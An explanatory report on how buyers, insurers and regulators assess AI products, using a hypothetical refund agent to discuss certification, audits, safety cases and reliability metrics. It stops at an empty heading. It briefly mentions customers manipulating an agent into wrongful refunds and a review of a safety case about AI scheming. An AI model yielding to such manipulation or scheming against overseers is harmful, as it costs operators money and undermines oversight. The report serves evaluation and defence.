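# Trust as a product requirement for AI: evaluation, certification and safety cases in deployed systems

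## What it means to require trust from an AI product

Assurance of an AI product means both justified confidence in a stated claim about the product and the work of producing that confidence. The practice comes from accounting, where an independent firm audits a company's accounts so that people outside the company can rely on them. The UK government gives this example in its roadmap for AI assurance.

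Companies that buy AI products now want something similar, and so do the insurers and regulators who deal with those companies. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, argues that whoever releases a system should have to prove that it performs as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the system is in use. A buyer can ask for evidence for particular claims, but it can't check on delivery whether a product meets a contract term as general as "trustworthy". People disagree a good deal about which claims matter and what evidence would support them.

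### A refund agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions through software tools as well as write replies, to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. The agent can look up an order, read the customer's history and the retailer's returns policy, write to the customer, pass the case to an employee, and refund the card that paid. It can refund up to $200 per request without anyone's approval, with no cap on the daily total. The retailer bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a language model licensed from a larger AI company.

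The agent could pay people who are owed nothing, including people who have worked out which sentences get a refund. It could refuse people who are owed one, more often when they write poor English. It could send one customer's address to another. Most of these errors cost little individually, but the agent handles many requests. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, it makes ten mistakes a day, and an update that caused it to approve everything at the limit would cost $2 million within a day. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the same problem from the insurer's side, where a badly calibrated inspection camera on a production line can pass a whole defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit.

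The $200 limit caps the loss on each refund but doesn't ensure that the refund is right. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar example from an executive at Shufti, a company that sells identity checks for AI agents. An agent authorized to pay up to $5,000 sends $4,000 and passes every check, but the account's owner never intended the payment. Likewise, a $150 refund for a box full of bricks is within the refund agent's limit.

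### Who asks for proof

The retailer's procurement and security staff have to decide whether to sign the contract. Their counterparts in healthcare, infrastructure and government increasingly demand certification evidence before signing, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

Regulators decide whether a product may go on the market, and whether someone broke the law once it is there. The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to show, through a conformity assessment, that a product meets the law's requirements before release, and to monitor it afterwards. A refund agent would probably fall outside that class, so the retailer's vendor is likely to face harder questions from customers and insurers than from EU regulators.

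Insurers have changed their position fastest. Until recently, ordinary business policies paid for losses involving AI because nothing in the wording excluded them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", and the other two each remove part of that. By mid-2026 there were 2,369 records of such exclusions across 49 states, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). In the same article, Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with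 evidence about AI risk, cautions that an insurer can file an exclusion without ever applying it.

(A mistaken refund is none of those injuries, so a general liability policy would probably never have paid for it. The retailer would look to its cyber or professional liability policies, where Kenneally found exclusions spreading too.)

Some insurers sell AI cover, and they want evidence about the product because they have little loss history to base prices on. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* names nearly all of these insurers. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy drops below a defined threshold. Armilla, which sells through Lloyd's of London, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies products before insuring them.

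The last party is the vendor's committee that decides whether a new version ships. It already has the raw test results, the list of known bugs and the engineers' private worries, while the other parties are trying to reconstruct some part of this information.

### What they receive

| Document | What the signer states | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Which controls the vendor has in place | The vendor |
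| Trust page | Which policies, reports and certificates the vendor holds | Usually nobody; the vendor publishes it |
| System card | What the system is, how its developer tested it, what limitations are known | The developer |
| Test report | How a particular version did on particular tests | Whoever ran the tests |
| Audit report | Whether the company's claims or controls held up under examination | An outside auditor, or an accountant in the case of a SOC 2 report |
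| Certificate | That an organisation, process or product meets a published standard | A certification body |
| Safety case | Why the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting | The vendor or the operator, sometimes with a reviewer's opinion attached |

The questionnaire is the most common of these and the easiest to read too much into. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) pairs each control with questions for the vendor, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and leaves room for the vendor to justify its answers. From a truthful yes, the retailer learns something about the vendor's audit policies but nothing about refunds. Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 to see whether a standard cybersecurity control would have helped, and for 329 of them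 (92%) she found none that applied. Her company sells an alternative and she classified the incidents herself, so the figure warrants some caution, but her reasoning is hard to dispute. A login check establishes who is acting and a software patch closes a known hole, but neither can establish that a decision the AI had authority to make was, in her words, "accurate, appropriate or within authority".

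Buyers who see a certificate need to know what was certified. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto points out that a certification body may have examined an organisation, its personnel, its systems or its products. All of these can appear as similar badges on a trust page. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how a company manages its AI work, while AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is for agents. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, that outside testers attack the agent every quarter, and that customers of a certified agent get insurance against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute has since teamed with AIUC on a joint certification for AI systems and agents.

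Audit reports vary in depth, and readers often can't tell by how much. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make the depth explicit. At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible.

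Safety cases come from older engineering fields. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the AI version as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A system that handles refunds is not expected to cause one, but the same kind of document can argue for a more modest claim, such as that wrongful payments will stay below some monthly sum.

Who did the assessing matters as much as the type of document. In a first-party assessment, the vendor examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the customer examines it or hires someone to. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both does. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry accepts vendors' self-assessments at Level 1 and requires an independent assessment at Level 2, according to its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. A buyer who checks only that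 a vendor is listed therefore doesn't learn whether the assessment was independent.

Brundage and colleagues favour third parties because outsiders are right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". But independent assurers aren't necessarily competent, and Partnership on AI argues that they have to earn trust in both their independence and their competence. Third parties also lack the retailer's real refund requests from last month. A second-party trial on those requests could easily be worth more than a third party's certificate. AIUC is hard to classify because it sells the certificate and also backs the insurance. Stan sees that as a strength, because someone loses money if the controls fail.

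### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the vendor's salesperson says that the refund agent "has been thoroughly tested and is safe". That could mean any of these:

1. Nobody saw a failure in testing.
2. The agent passed the test.
3. The agent will behave properly in use.
4. The agent cannot fail.

A record with no observed failures describes past performance, and its strength as evidence depends on how thoroughly people looked for failures. Suppose a vendor runs 1,000 test requests and its agent handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The clean run is therefore good evidence that the agent fails on fewer than about three requests in a thousand. At 10,000 requests a day, that could still mean nearly 30 failures daily. To support a claim of fewer than one failure a day at the same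 95% confidence level, the vendor would need about 30,000 clean tests. These figures assume that the test requests are a random sample of live requests.

Somebody has to set the pass mark for a test. If the mark is 98% on 2,000 scripted requests, an agent can pass with 40 errors, and the same error rate on a retailer's 10,000 daily requests would mean 200 errors a day. That may be acceptable if the retailer's human staff were making 300. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that verifying a model's safety is meaningless without a standard, ideally one that people agree is sufficient for the specific application. By that reasoning, a pass is of no use to the retailer unless the vendor also states what the test was, what the pass mark was, and which uses the test was meant to cover.

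The retailer is buying the claim about behaviour in use, which is a prediction. It needs all the support the testing claims need, plus some reason to think that live customers' requests will resemble the test requests and that nothing important will change after the test. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that benchmark scores often fail to predict performance in deployment, because safety there depends on who uses the system and for what.

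No amount of testing can prove that an AI product cannot fail. The closest alternative is a narrow guarantee from another part of the system. For example, if the payment service rejects any refund above $200, an AI agent can't issue a $5,000 refund whatever it writes, as long as the payment service works.

### Model, product and deployment

The prediction also has to be about the deployment, because that is where refunds go wrong, but much of the published evidence is about models. The *model* is the language model the vendor licenses. The *product* is what the vendor sells, which includes the model along with instructions, tools and safeguards. The *deployment* is the product as this retailer has configured it, with its returns policy, $200 limit, customers and one particular version of the model.

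Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents. Only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, and they found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Nearly all of the agents ran on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), so a buyer comparing rival products by their models' system cards may well be reading the same card for both. The public record is thin, though the index leaves out specialised products such as a refund agent, and a developer that publishes nothing may still test a lot and show customers the results under a confidentiality agreement.

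The layers around the model change how it behaves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' workflows among the factors that affect behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess safety without them. It adds that the model's owner may update the model outside the control of the system's operator, in which case the assessed configuration no longer exists. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that web search and the modality through which people used a model both changed its output. Tests that reach the model through a programming interface and score only accuracy would miss these differences.

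Even specialists can be unsure which parts of an AI system a safety case covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. For a retailer that deploys an AI agent, the same ambiguity could lead to a lawsuit. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes how the business might blame the developer, and the developer might reply that the business misconfigured the agent.

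### Why careful vendors struggle to prove it

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the market is set up so that careful vendors can't stand out, even with all this documentation in circulation.

Suppose two vendors sell refund agents to retailers. One pays for a safety team, outside testers to attack its agent, and months of monitoring. The other spends nothing on these but makes much the same claims on its trust page. A retailer can't tell the two apart, so it discounts both sets of claims equally, and the careful vendor can't charge more to recover what it spent. Sellers have little reason to supply quality that buyers can't see, a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 as the "market for lemons", with used cars as the standard example.

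Telling buyers more doesn't fix this problem and may hurt the vendor. A vendor that documents its agent's weaknesses gives competitors, regulators and plaintiffs information they can use against it, and a risk it documented but didn't fix can look worse in court than one it never mentioned. A rival that discloses nothing avoids these problems. Buyers can't verify the disclosures, so the candid vendor gains little trust by making them.

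Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten existing instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels, on whether they give the market a usable signal. Six scored "none", three scored "partial", and one, a Swiss consumer label called the Digital Trust Label, scored "strong". They propose independent certification based on real-world outcomes. They see an encouraging precedent in SOC 2, an accountants' report on security controls, which spread without a legal requirement because large customers began to insist on it.

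The paper's account of the problem seems more convincing than its proposed solution. Even that account rests mostly on economic reasoning, since the paper doesn't measure whether careful AI vendors fail to earn a premium. The most direct data is a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. That sample is small and includes only investors. Unlike a used-car buyer, a retailer can also run a month's trial, cancel, or demand a warranty that a careless vendor couldn't afford to honour.

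A certificate distinguishes the two vendors only if the careless one finds it harder to get. If both can qualify by writing the same policies, the retailer still can't tell which one is careless. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many buyers choose on price, convenience, speed or brand and may not care about the signal at all.

There are five main views on what the retailer should ask for instead of the salesperson's word:

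- Certify the organisation, because a vendor that manages its work well, and lets an outsider confirm it, is more likely to build a good agent and to fix a bad one.
- Test the product, because the only way to learn how an agent handles requests and attacks is to give it some.
- Demand a written safety case, so that the vendor has to say exactly why this deployment is safe enough and critics have something definite to attack.
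- Judge by results in use, because errors, complaints and insurance claims after release are what everyone was trying to predict in the first place.
- Rely on the AI less, by surrounding the agent with fixed limits, independent checks and human approval until its own good behaviour matters much less.

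## The case for certifying the organisation

People who favour certifying the organisation point out that AI products change quickly. The retailer's vendor may rewrite the agent's instructions every week, and the vendor's supplier may change the model too, so any test report soon goes out of date. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word and Excel, at first ran only on OpenAI's models, but Neowin reports that it also offered Anthropic's Claude by the time of its 2026 audit. Test scores for the OpenAI-only version would have been a poor guide to the 2026 product, but Microsoft was still choosing the models and deciding when to release them.

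Testing can't cover everything, because customers describe their problems in their own words. Even supporting a claim of fewer than one failure a day takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the vendor would have to repeat them after every change. Some faults will get through, and the retailer's loss then depends on how quickly the vendor notices. Suppose an update causes 200 wrongful refunds a day, averaging $50 each. The retailer loses $10,000 if the vendor watches refund rates and restores the old version the next morning, but $300,000 if the vendor finds out from the month-end accounts. The agent's test scores could be identical in both cases.

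To learn which kind of vendor it has, the retailer would need to read change records and incident tickets and question the engineers. Few vendors would open their files to several hundred customers, but a vendor can open them to one auditor, whose conclusions all the customers can use. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits are two common ways of doing this.

### Inside a SOC 2 examination

A SOC 2 report begins with the vendor's management describing the system, including what it has promised customers, and signing an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the agent. The accountant then adds an opinion on management's assertion and, in a Type 2 report, a description of each test and its result (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*,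 2022, an appendix to the Blanco-Best written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans).

The accountant judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and management chooses whether to include the others. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised, is closest to what the retailer cares about, but a vendor can leave it out. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, for example, lists the other four categories for its developer platform and its business versions of ChatGPT.

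The criteria are general, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. The institute provides "points of focus" as guidance, but a company doesn't need a control for every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The accountant decides whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, usually three months to a year. The retailer should want Type 2, because a vendor could get a Type 1 report for an approval rule that its engineers started following last week.

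Accountants test most controls on a sample. Suppose the vendor made 300 changes to its agent during the period, and the accountant asks for the approval records of 25. If engineers skipped approval for 30 of the 300, the chance that all 25 were approved is about 6%. If they skipped it for six, the chance is nearly 60%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting frequent lapses than occasional ones, though a single unapproved change could cause the agent to pay out at its limit all day.

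When a sampled change has no approval record, the accountant reports an exception and considers whether the other controls still satisfy the criterion. If they do, the opinion stays "unqualified" (clean). Otherwise, the accountant qualifies the opinion by naming what fell short or, if the failure is serious enough, issues an adverse opinion. A clean opinion can therefore come with several exceptions, and the retailer has to read the test results near the back of the report to find them.

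Two features of the report matter especially for an AI agent. Management, not the accountant, is responsible for identifying the risks, as the auditor's letter states in a report published by the compliance-software company OneTrust. If a vendor never considered that customers might talk the agent into refunds, it may have no control against this for the accountant to test. Management may also "carve out" its suppliers, which leaves their controls out of the description. If the refund vendor carves out the company that supplies its language model, the retailer learns nothing from the report about how that company manages the model.

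The retailer also has to check that the report is real. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a "SOC 2" that a client's software supplier had written entirely by itself. It contained a system description, a list of controls and management's assertion, but no accountant's opinion.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) has ten clauses. The last seven contain the requirements, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support (mainly staff and resources), operation, performance evaluation and improvement. DQS, a certifier, describes the four annexes that follow: a reference list of controls (Annex A), guidance on applying them (Annex B), possible objectives and sources of risk (Annex C), and notes on use in different sectors (Annex D).

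The refund vendor would first define which of its activities the management system covers. It would then carry out a risk assessment to identify what could stop it from meeting its own objectives for the agent, such as fraudsters learning which sentences get a refund. In a separate impact assessment, it would consider how the agent could affect individuals, groups and society. It ought to notice there that the agent might wrongly refuse refunds to customers who write poor English, even if those refusals never cost the vendor anything.

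Next the vendor chooses controls and checks them against the 38 in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs. These include validating the AI system before release, monitoring it in operation, keeping event logs and planning how to tell users about incidents. The vendor then lists the controls in a statement of applicability and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. After that it has to run the management system, audit itself, have top management review the results, and correct what went wrong.

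The standard does not set a pass mark anywhere in this process. The vendor must decide how to validate its agent and keep the evidence, but it can choose whether 98% or 99.9% is good enough. This is probably unavoidable, because the same standard has to suit both refund agents and medical scanners.

The certifier then audits in two stages. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, reproduces the rules. In stage 1, the auditors review the management system's design on paper and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check that the system works in practice and that the company follows "its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch people work and sample records. At the refund vendor, they might pull the validation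 record for a recent release and ask the engineer who signed it what she did.

The certifier must verify the fix for any major failure to meet a requirement before it grants the certificate, but for a minor failure it only has to accept the company's plan to fix it. The auditors may not recommend particular solutions, since they could then be auditing their own advice. Somebody who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on whether to grant the certificate.

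A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller "surveillance" audit, when they look at complaints, recent changes and whether the company fixed earlier problems. They carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, got its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* reports a similarly clean result for Copilot in March 2026.

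It's hard to know how much a clean result means because the audits are short. According to the standard estimates published by Sensiba, an audit firm, a company with 26 to 45 people working on AI needs 6 auditor days if it only develops or provides AI systems, and 11.5 if it has several roles. In six days, auditors can easily discover that nobody keeps validation records, but they can judge the quality of the validation for a few releases at most.

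### What certifiers have to show

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for certifiers. ISO (2025) presents it as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. AWS, Anthropic and others had their certificates before it was published.

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. Auditors must also have taken part in earlier management-system audits. A year with AI systems is not much experience for judging whether a company validates a language-model agent properly, although the team as a whole must know the relevant technology and the client's line of business. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management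 system that failed. Buyers who care about finding and fixing faults should value that skill highly.

The independence rules are stricter. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, may not carry out their internal audits, and may not outsource the work. If a client refuses to show source code or raw data, the certifier must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them, and call off the audit if it can't. But the client still pays the certifier, and the controversy over the compliance startup Delve has made buyers warier of paperwork that vendors pay for.

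Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, which certified both Anthropic (2025) and the customer-service company Intercom. (When Salesforce announces that it has "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation" for its Agentforce agents, it means certification.)

### Reading the scope

OpenAI, Microsoft and the business-software company ServiceNow also hold certificates. Elmer (2025), ServiceNow's general counsel, writes in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* that the certificate "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". According to a footnote, its scope is "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools, "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider".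 The footnote cites version 1.0 of the statement of applicability, dated August 22, 2025.

The footnote is the part a buyer can use, because it identifies the management system as the thing certified and the buyer can ask for that version of the statement to see which controls the company left out. The sentence in the main text reads much more like a claim about the product. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, a company may not refer to its certificate in a way that implies a product is certified, and the certificate must state that it doesn't authorise product labels.

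OpenAI's certificate is broader and covers "OpenAI's consumer and business AI products and models". The coverage of its other audits varies by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that ChatGPT Enterprise is covered by SOC 2 and two ISO certificates for security and privacy. Presence, OpenAI's platform for customer-service agents and the closest thing on the list to a refund agent, is covered by only two of the three. A retailer seeing the badges on OpenAI's main security page could easily assume that all of them applied to Presence.

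### What the retailer would learn

Suppose the refund vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report, both covering the refund agent. The retailer can then reasonably believe that the vendor has a process for approving and validating changes, that someone there has thought about wrongful refusals, and that complaints reach a person who has to deal with them. It can also expect an outside auditor to check again within a year. These safeguards affect whether a bad update would last a day or a month.

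But a certificate still wouldn't show how often the agent refunds the wrong person. Certifiers sometimes acknowledge this limitation. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for AWS, which concerns cloud security, says it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because the assessment relied on samples.

The retailer also wouldn't know from the vendor's certificate whether its own deployment is sound. An employee could load last year's returns policy or type $2,000 instead of $200, and the certificate would still be valid. Certificates don't pass down the supply chain either. AWS tells customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* makes customers who need the certificate responsible for having their own Copilot set-up assessed. To be certified, the refund vendor and the retailer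 would each need their own assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 certification alone also doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286.

A sensible retailer would therefore ask for more than the certificate, starting with the statement of applicability and any exceptions in the SOC 2 report. It could also ask the vendor to show, with records, how it handled one real fault, from the first alert to the correction. A vendor with a working management system should be able to do that in an afternoon.

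### Evidence from workplace safety

The case for certifying organisations assumes that companies with certified processes get better results. The best evidence that they do comes from OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to have certain processes but set no limit on the number of incidents.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. It finds that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

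They combined two techniques to separate that head start from any effect of certification. Propensity score matching pairs each certified workplace with an uncertified one that was about as likely to seek certification, judging by its recorded characteristics. Difference-in-differences then compares how injuries changed in each group. If cases fell from 10 to 7 at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at their matches, the estimated effect of certification would be a reduction of two cases. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

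Buyers benefit from both findings. Even if certification had changed nothing, a certificate sought mostly by careful companies would still help buyers identify them. The market for AI products lacks such a signal. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety after certification among 211 listed US manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next.

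The main weakness of the 20% estimate is that matching can only account for factors recorded in the data. A new plant manager who cares about safety might seek the certificate and also reduce injuries by other means, and the estimate would attribute the whole reduction to the certificate. The figure is also an average, so many certified workplaces may have seen no improvement. Across six Iranian companies, three of them certified, injury rates were no lower in the certified years, though the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

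Factory injuries are also very different from wrongly refused refunds. Colleagues notice when a worker is injured on the premises, and US employers generally have to record the case and pay for it. A customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal may leave no trace in the vendor's records, and the vendor loses nothing. A management system that works by making people respond to recorded failures would probably help less with refunds. ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that researchers have had little time to run the same comparison on AI vendors.

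If the 20% reduction did carry over, an agent that made 200 errors a day would make 160. That would be worth having, but the retailer would still need another way to find out whether the starting figure was 200 or 2,000.

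## The case for testing the product

The retailer can give the agent a sample of refund requests and count the mistakes to find out whether it makes 200 errors a day or 2,000. People who favour testing think the retailer should judge the agent by this count alone. Policies, training records and approval logs help the retailer only if they improve what the agent does, and a good test measures that directly.

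Test results are also harder to imitate than paperwork. A careless vendor can copy a careful vendor's policies in an afternoon, but it can't match the test results unless it has seen the questions. If the retailer doubts a result, it can run the test again.

The test has to cover the deployment as well as the model, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out. Boulbaba Ben Amor of Inception, an Abu Dhabi company that builds industry-specific AI products, also wants separate tests for fields such as healthcare, education and finance, according to Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025). For the refund agent, this means testing with the retailer's own returns policy, its $200 limit, and the kinds of requests its customers send, including those in poor English.

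### What an average score hides

Most agent tests report only the share of tasks the agent completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

Suppose two refund agents get the same test score, each handling 90% of requests correctly. One fails on every gift-card order and no others, so the retailer can send those to an employee. The other fails on a different tenth of the requests each time, so nobody can tell in advance which refunds to check.

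Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries judge their equipment. From these practices they identified four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and defined twelve measures across them, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

Consistency is about whether the agent does the same thing when it gets the same request again. To measure outcome consistency, testers run each of *T* tasks several times and work out *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that task. They then average over the tasks:

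outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If the agent approves a valid refund in three runs out of five, *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. An agent that refused every valid refund would score 1, so the score means little without the accuracy figure. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that decided by tossing a coin would average 0.2, not 0. The other consistency measures compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it used.

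Robustness is about how much accuracy the agent loses when conditions change. For rewordings of the same request:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded requests ÷ accuracy on the original requests, with a maximum of 1

An agent that handles 90% of the original requests correctly but only 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.8 (72/90). Similar ratios cover technical faults, such as a database that doesn't respond, and harmless changes in format, such as a new way of writing dates.

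Predictability is about whether the agent's stated confidence is any guide to its results. Testers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, sort the *N* tasks into groups by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share the agent got right:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of tasks in a group. Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence on 60 refunds and gets 54 right, then reports 70% on another 40 and gets 20 right. The gap is 0 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so calibration is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92.

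An agent can be well calibrated without helping the retailer pick which refunds an employee should check. If it reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't distinguish one refund from another. Discrimination, a separate measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

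Safety, in this paper's narrow sense, combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm could follow:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one, and a task with several violations is scored by its most severe one. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 20 refunds out of 1,000, with 16 low violations and four high ones. The average severity is 0.4, so the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.992. That is close to a perfect 1, even though the same violation rate would produce 40 high-severity violations a day at 10,000 requests. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score can evidently hide them too, so the retailer would do better to ask for the number of violations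 at each severity level.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. The test then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. τ-bench is about as close to a refund agent's work as public benchmarks get. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

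Each model attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. They injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls, and they renamed data fields and changed date formats. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, searched the transcripts for violations such as skipping an identity check.

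Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved much less. It made moderate gains on τ-bench and barely moved on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones. The models tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which could matter a lot if, for example, a model refunds a customer before checking the returns policy.

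Most models scored near the maximum for coping with faults and format changes, but the fault test may have been too gentle. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would persist after three retries, which is roughly 2% of all calls. Rewording was a harder test. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because an airline booking system leaves fewer ways to act on a misreading.

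Calibration improved in newer models, and Anthropic's Claude models were the best calibrated. But on τ-bench all the models were overconfident, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better. A retailer that let the agent pay whenever it reported high confidence would have gained almost nothing by using that rule.

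The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone buying an agent to handle refunds.

Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. All the models were much more accurate on these tasks, and predictability and safety improved for nearly all of them. A model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, which suggests that those weaknesses come from the models, not the benchmark. A retailer that writes its own test should expect to make similar mistakes, and should check the answer key whenever the agent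 fails a task.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limits of their study. They used two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and other software could give different results. A language model judged safety, and its judgments may be unreliable. Switching off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The researchers also left out deliberate attacks, so the results don't cover customers who look for wording that gets them a refund. AIUC-1's quarterly attack tests could help cover such cases.

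Better models might make much of this redundant. An agent that never errs is perfectly consistent, and one that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96 on outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfect agent but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the gap may already be smaller. Even at 99% accuracy, though, the refund agent would make 100 mistakes a day, and the retailer would want to know whether it failed on the same kinds of request each day.

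### How many tests are enough

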